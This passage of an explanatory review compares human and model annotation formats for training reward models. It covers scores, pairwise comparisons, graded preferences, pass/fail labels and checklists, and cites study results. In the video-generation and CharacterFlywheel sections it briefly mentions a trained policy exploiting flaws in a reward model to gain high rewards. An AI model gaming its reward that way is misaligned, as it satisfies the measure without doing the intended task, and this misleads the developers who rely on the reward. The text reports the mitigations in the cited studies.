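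Even the human reversals may have little to do with format, since different people did the scoring and the comparing. When the researchers checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side was a tie, agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agreed 63% of the time, so people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. Format may still have some effect, because the labels in the table each combined three workers' answers, which should have made them more consistent than one worker's. But that effect is much smaller than the 60% figure suggests.

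GPT-3.5-Turbo annotated in both formats, so a change of annotator can't explain its inconsistency. The researchers asked it to compare each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its answer changed with the order, which produced ties on 47% of pairs. Its scores tied even more often, on 57% of pairs, because it gave most responses a 5 or a 6.

In a third format, the researchers collected scores for both responses in a pair together. The order of these scores differed from the order of the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, even though both formats asked for numbers. One possible cause is that seeing a response next to another changes how people or models judge it, although ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the difference here too.

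### Which format trained the better chatbot

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, by regression, and another on its comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. They had too few human judgements to use for training. They used best-of-64 sampling instead of reinforcement learning, so Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each instruction and the reward model picked the one with the highest reward. They then measured how often the chosen responses beat those of a stronger OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, on 553 new instructions.

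| How Alpaca's response was chosen | Win rate when people compared | Gain when people compared | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | | |
| By the reward model trained on scores | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| By the reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on scores when people compared the responses, but slightly worse when people scored them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward model does better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training data. They found the same pattern after converting the scores into pairs for training, so the regression loss was not the cause.

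The evidence for the reversal is weak. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so a difference of 0.7 points between the two gains in the last column means little. A safer reading is that comparisons revealed an advantage that scores did not. The researchers also paid $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, so they did not test the two formats on equal budgets. And best-of-64 sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so a regression model gains nothing from predicting how far apart the responses are.

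### Matched data from the same annotators

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) ran a cleaner test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, training both kinds of reward model on judgements of the same prompts and responses. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why in writing. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

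Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those answers differed widely or the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 for the original answers to 0.878 for the final set. Much of that rise was inevitable, since the researchers had removed the answers that differed most.

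Here the two formats largely matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Unlike Bansal's crowd workers, NVIDIA's annotators scored a pair of responses and then compared them, and NVIDIA averaged several people's answers. The formats may also have matched for InstructGPT's annotators, who scored first too. But NVIDIA's comparisons did add some detail, since annotators still preferred one response 45.5% of the time when both had the same helpfulness score.

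### Putting strength into the loss

Annotators' grades of "slightly better", "better" and "much better" restore some of the information about strength that a plain ranking leaves out. Wang and colleagues recorded them as 1, 2 and 3, and tested two ways of using this number, *m*, in training. One came from Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and subtracts *m* as a margin:

*margin loss = −log(sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other) − m))*

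The other, which they introduced themselves, multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*:

*scaled loss = −m × log(sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other)))*

| Annotator's grade | Current reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better (3) | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Slightly better (1) | 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Much better (3) | 4 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

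The margin loss keeps pushing the rewards apart until the gap is well above *m*. The scaled loss gives a "much better" pair more weight, as if it appeared three times in the data, without setting a particular size for the gap.

Both losses bring back noise from differences in how annotators use the scale, which plain choices exclude. An annotator's severity still cancels, because she is grading a difference. But if she writes "much better" where another would write "better", her judgements get a larger margin or more weight. Agreement before filtering was a modest 0.489, so people often differed over direction or strength. Most prompts in InstructGPT's data had one annotator, so OpenAI could not have averaged grades or removed outliers as NVIDIA did.

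### Regression against Bradley-Terry

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

| Training of the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five kinds of score | 92.4 |
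| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Regression scored 93.0 and the best version of Bradley-Terry scored 92.7, a negligible difference because chance can move a score by about a point on a test of this size. Plain Bradley-Terry, the kind of loss OpenAI used for InstructGPT, was 1.5 points behind regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave, including how strong their preferences were.

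The combined method starts with a regression model trained on helpfulness scores, then trains it further on comparisons, using the scaled loss. The final step, extrapolation, moves the model's parameters further in the direction the second round of training moved them. The researchers tried nearly thirty settings for how far to go. The gain from 93.0 to 93.7 is small, and neither the plain nor the margin loss improved on the regression model, so the evidence that the two formats complement each other comes only from the scaled loss.

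RewardBench, like most such benchmarks, compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether a reward model's scores show when both responses are bad. Regression predictions usually stay within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final combined model's rewards, by contrast, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues warn that such a number can be interpreted only by comparison with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

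They also trained chatbots directly on the graded comparisons, using three versions of direct preference optimization that correspond to the three losses. The strength information that helped the reward model made no clear difference to these chatbots. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, they scored 52.8 with the plain version, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with scaling, each plus or minus about 3 points. The starting model had scored 55.7, but all three versions improved on it in two other tests.

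### Good or bad

The simplest score marks a response as either good or bad, as when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some algorithms, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), train models directly on these labels, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. They don't need two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can use feedback on the single response a user saw.

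A good/bad label records absolute quality, which a ranking leaves out, since an annotator can reject every response to a prompt. But the result again depends on how strict the annotator is. A strict annotator fails some responses that a lenient one passes, and there is no second judgement from the same annotator to cancel the difference. The label also doesn't show which of two good responses is better.

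*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this format on computer-generated videos. Five annotators judged a sample of videos both individually, as pass or fail, and by comparing them. The criteria were fairly concrete, such as whether movement was physically plausible or a person's body was deformed.

| | Pass or fail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 77.3% | 54.7% |
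| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |

This is one of the few direct tests in which people agreed more when they judged items separately. If quality and errors follow bell curves, about half of the videos pass and the pairs are random, equally careful annotators should reach the same kappa in both formats. The gap is therefore evidence for pass/fail labels, but it has other possible explanations. A kappa of 0.35 with 54.7% agreement implies a chance level of about 30%, which is possible only if the comparison task offered at least four answers, so the annotators apparently had to make a finer distinction than picking a winner. Videos made from the same prompt may also have been closer in quality to each other than videos across the whole set.

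Lian and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of videos with a Bradley-Terry loss, rather than training it to predict the labels directly. They paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts. They also paired passing videos with each other as ties, with half a vote for each, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. They didn't pair failing videos as ties because one video can fail much more badly than another.

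On the same labels, this pairwise loss reached 78.5% accuracy, while a loss that treated each video separately as a pass or a fail reached 76.0%. Separate judgements can therefore be easier for people even when pairs are better for training. Including the ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it raised the motion quality score of the video generator trained with that model from 0.17 to 0.33. The researchers attribute this to the ties preventing the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high rewards, which the generator could then learn to exploit.

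In robotics, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) combines the formats in a similar way. It starts with clips labelled separately, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Its training method takes one clip with each label, ranks the clips by predicted reward and measures how far each clip's rank is from the rank of its label. If the reward model swaps the neutral and bad clips, each is one place out, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The loss uses only the order of the labels, so "good" need not be as far above "neutral" as "neutral" is above "bad".

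With simulated labels on robot tasks, this method matched or outperformed methods based on comparisons. The test with human participants compared it only with another method that learns from ratings. Participants varied considerably in how they rated, as the severity argument predicts, but reported that the work was not very demanding. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a study by White and colleagues (2024) in which people found rating clips less mentally taxing than comparing them. Christiano and colleagues had reported that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, though a task can be easier without producing more consistent answers.

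### Lists of yes/no questions

A developer can replace one overall score with many narrow questions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, wrote 61 yes/no questions about images and 64 about videos. Trained annotators answered them for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, with more than ten worked examples for each judgement. The researchers trained a model to answer the same questions and calculated the reward as a weighted sum:

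*reward = sum of the weights of all the questions answered "yes"*

Suppose the questions for the apple responses are whether the advice would keep the slices pale (weight 2), whether the response is free of false or harmful advice (1), and whether it explains what to do (0.5). Response A earns 3.5. "Lemon juice." earns 3 because it doesn't explain how to use the juice. The explanation of browning earns 1, and the advice to leave the slices in the sun earns 0.5. Anyone can see why one response scored higher than another, and if all the responses are bad, they all get low rewards.

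Xu and colleagues estimated the weights from people's comparisons of 44,000 pairs of whole images and 1,795 pairs of whole videos, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the weighted sums. Their method thus used annotators' separate answers to describe each item and comparisons to determine how much each answer mattered.

The checklist can also introduce errors. Annotators must decide how much deformity justifies a "yes", so they still have to judge severity for each question. Anything missing from the list has no effect on the reward, and a weight learned across many prompts may be wrong for a particular one. For example, explaining what to do matters less when the user asked for a one-word answer.

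The checklist reward did well at matching people's choices but was not always the best. With ties left out, its accuracy was 72.1% on the researchers' own video benchmark, about 10 points above the best competing model. On an existing image benchmark, its accuracy was 81.7%, below the 83.5% of a reward model that scored images without a checklist.

### The 89% figure

Lian and colleagues cite two agreement figures in favour of yes/no questions. Annotators reached about 89% agreement on checklists, whereas annotators in another study, who scored videos on a multi-level scale, had a kappa below 0.1. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the contrast is much weaker than it looks.

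The 89% comes from Xu and colleagues, who report 89.29% consistency for images and 89.33% for videos, with no correction for chance. If half of the answers were "yes", kappa would be about 0.79. If 90% were "yes", two annotators would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.41. Many checklist questions are about rare defects, so 0.79 may be too high.

The low kappa comes from *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators scored five aspects of each video as bad, average or good. In one of two trials, kappa was below 0.1 for two aspects and between 0.13 and 0.57 for the other three. In the other trial, it was between 0.27 and 0.49 for all five. For visual quality, one of the two aspects with kappa below 0.1, annotators gave matching scores 79% of the time. Kappa was still only 0.09 because nearly all the videos apparently received the same score, which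 put chance agreement at about 77%.

In spot checks, He and colleagues found that several annotators in this project were too lenient, a problem people usually blame on scores. These annotators often gave high scores to poor videos, so the team retrained them. Better preparation can make a multi-level scale work. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators scored videos from 1 to 5 after practising on annotated examples, with a checklist for each aspect. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 across three aspects in two trials. Each trial had only 30 videos, but the result suggests that scores are not always noisy.

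### Using scores to anchor comparisons

In the painting study, where experts both scored and compared the same works, Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to combine the results. They ordered the paintings mainly by the comparisons. They then used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as anchors, fixed points that tie the order to the 1-to-5 scale without relying on every individual score.

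To check the results, Zhao and colleagues combined the data using two statistical methods. With anchors, the methods agreed on the better painting in 98.5% of pairs, and their scores differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.28. The anchors make the scores more stable, but both methods used the same ones, so a mistake in the anchors would affect both. They also report that comparisons still had higher agreement when they equalised the number of judgements in each format, which makes it less likely that comparisons did better only because the experts made so many of them.

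Reward models for language could use anchors in the same way. Annotators would rank most responses and carefully score a small set, with several people scoring each response in that set.

### When a model is the judge

Developers now often use a language model instead of a person to judge responses, which removes two of the main reasons for preferring comparisons to scores. Using a single model avoids differences in severity between raters. If each response is sent in a separate query, the model also has no record of earlier responses, so its scoring can't drift through the day.

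Models that write out a grade have a different problem because they tend to use few distinct values, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with its 5s and 6s. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that reward models that answer in words are typically limited to yes/no verdicts or a short scale. In tests by Lian and colleagues, one such model picked the better of two videos only 1.75% of the time on one task, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it gave most pairs identical scores and the test counted ties as mistakes. Ties also hinder reinforcement learning, since a policy can't learn to prefer one of two responses with equal rewards.

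The order of the responses affects comparisons by models more than comparisons by humans. Wang and colleagues found that their human annotators favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points, which may partly reflect real differences in quality. They cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who measured a position bias of between 25% and 75% in that year's versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Asking in both orders, as Bansal's group did, exposes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons and leaves many pairs without a winner.

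A model that reads both responses isn't necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained one to write a comparison of two responses and then name the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for a regression model that scored each response separately. Training it to name the better response without an explanation raised its score to 90.0. They suspect the task is harder because the model must in effect judge each response and then compare the results. They had only about 6,800 training pairs, and newer models write much better explanations, so the gap may not persist.

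*RewardAnything* (2025) argues the opposite, that scoring responses separately misses the differences between them and captures people's preferences only superficially. It also points out that comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of responses grows.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of comparisons a model needed to score paintings from 4.5 million to about 31,000. They had a model that can read images compare every pair in a pool of 50 paintings, which gave each one a rating. They then compared each new painting with 10 from the pool and calculated its score from the results. Finally, they trained the same model to give such scores directly.

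| Training data for the model | Average rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| Its own separate scores | 0.557 |
| Its own comparisons, by majority vote | 0.628 |
| Scores derived from its comparisons with the pool | 0.709 |

This model's comparisons contained more usable information than its separate scores. Because the same judge produced both, differences in severity between annotators can't be the reason. The result supports the older idea that relative judgement is easier in itself, though one model's judgements of Chinese paintings are limited evidence about text.

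### What developers use now

Reward models are still usually trained on comparisons. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice, with scores often kept as additional information about the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says comparisons are popular because they are simple and fit easily into probability models of choice, but doesn't mention lower noise. It lists rankings, numerical scores, labels for individual rules and written criticism as other options.

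Many developers collect more detail about preferences than they use to train the reward model. In its early work on RLHF, the AI company Anthropic had annotators grade the difference between two responses on an eight-point scale, but trained the reward model only on which response they preferred. Others start with scores and turn them into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-scored response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Wang and colleagues tried a similar conversion in early experiments and got worse results than with real comparisons, probably because responses with equal scores often differ in quality.

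*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot system that uses two kinds of reward model, both trained on people's comparisons. One gives each response its own reward, and developers use it for reinforcement learning. The other compares two responses and selects the better one. The developers use both for evaluation, partly because a policy that has learned to exploit flaws in one reward model is less likely to exploit flaws in the other.

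Separate scores remain useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for this because a developer can set a fixed threshold, such as keeping only responses with a predicted helpfulness above 3. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, and their most accurate model was of this type. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* treats the rewards of Bradley-Terry models as absolute measures of quality that are suitable for thresholding, which is too strong a claim for models trained only on comparisons within prompts.

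For some tasks, developers no longer need human rankings or scores. A program can check a mathematical answer or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the required letter, and developers can then pair correct responses with incorrect ones. Many new projects also replace human annotators with AI feedback or existing reward models because of the cost. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much of the preference data behind them still comes from people.
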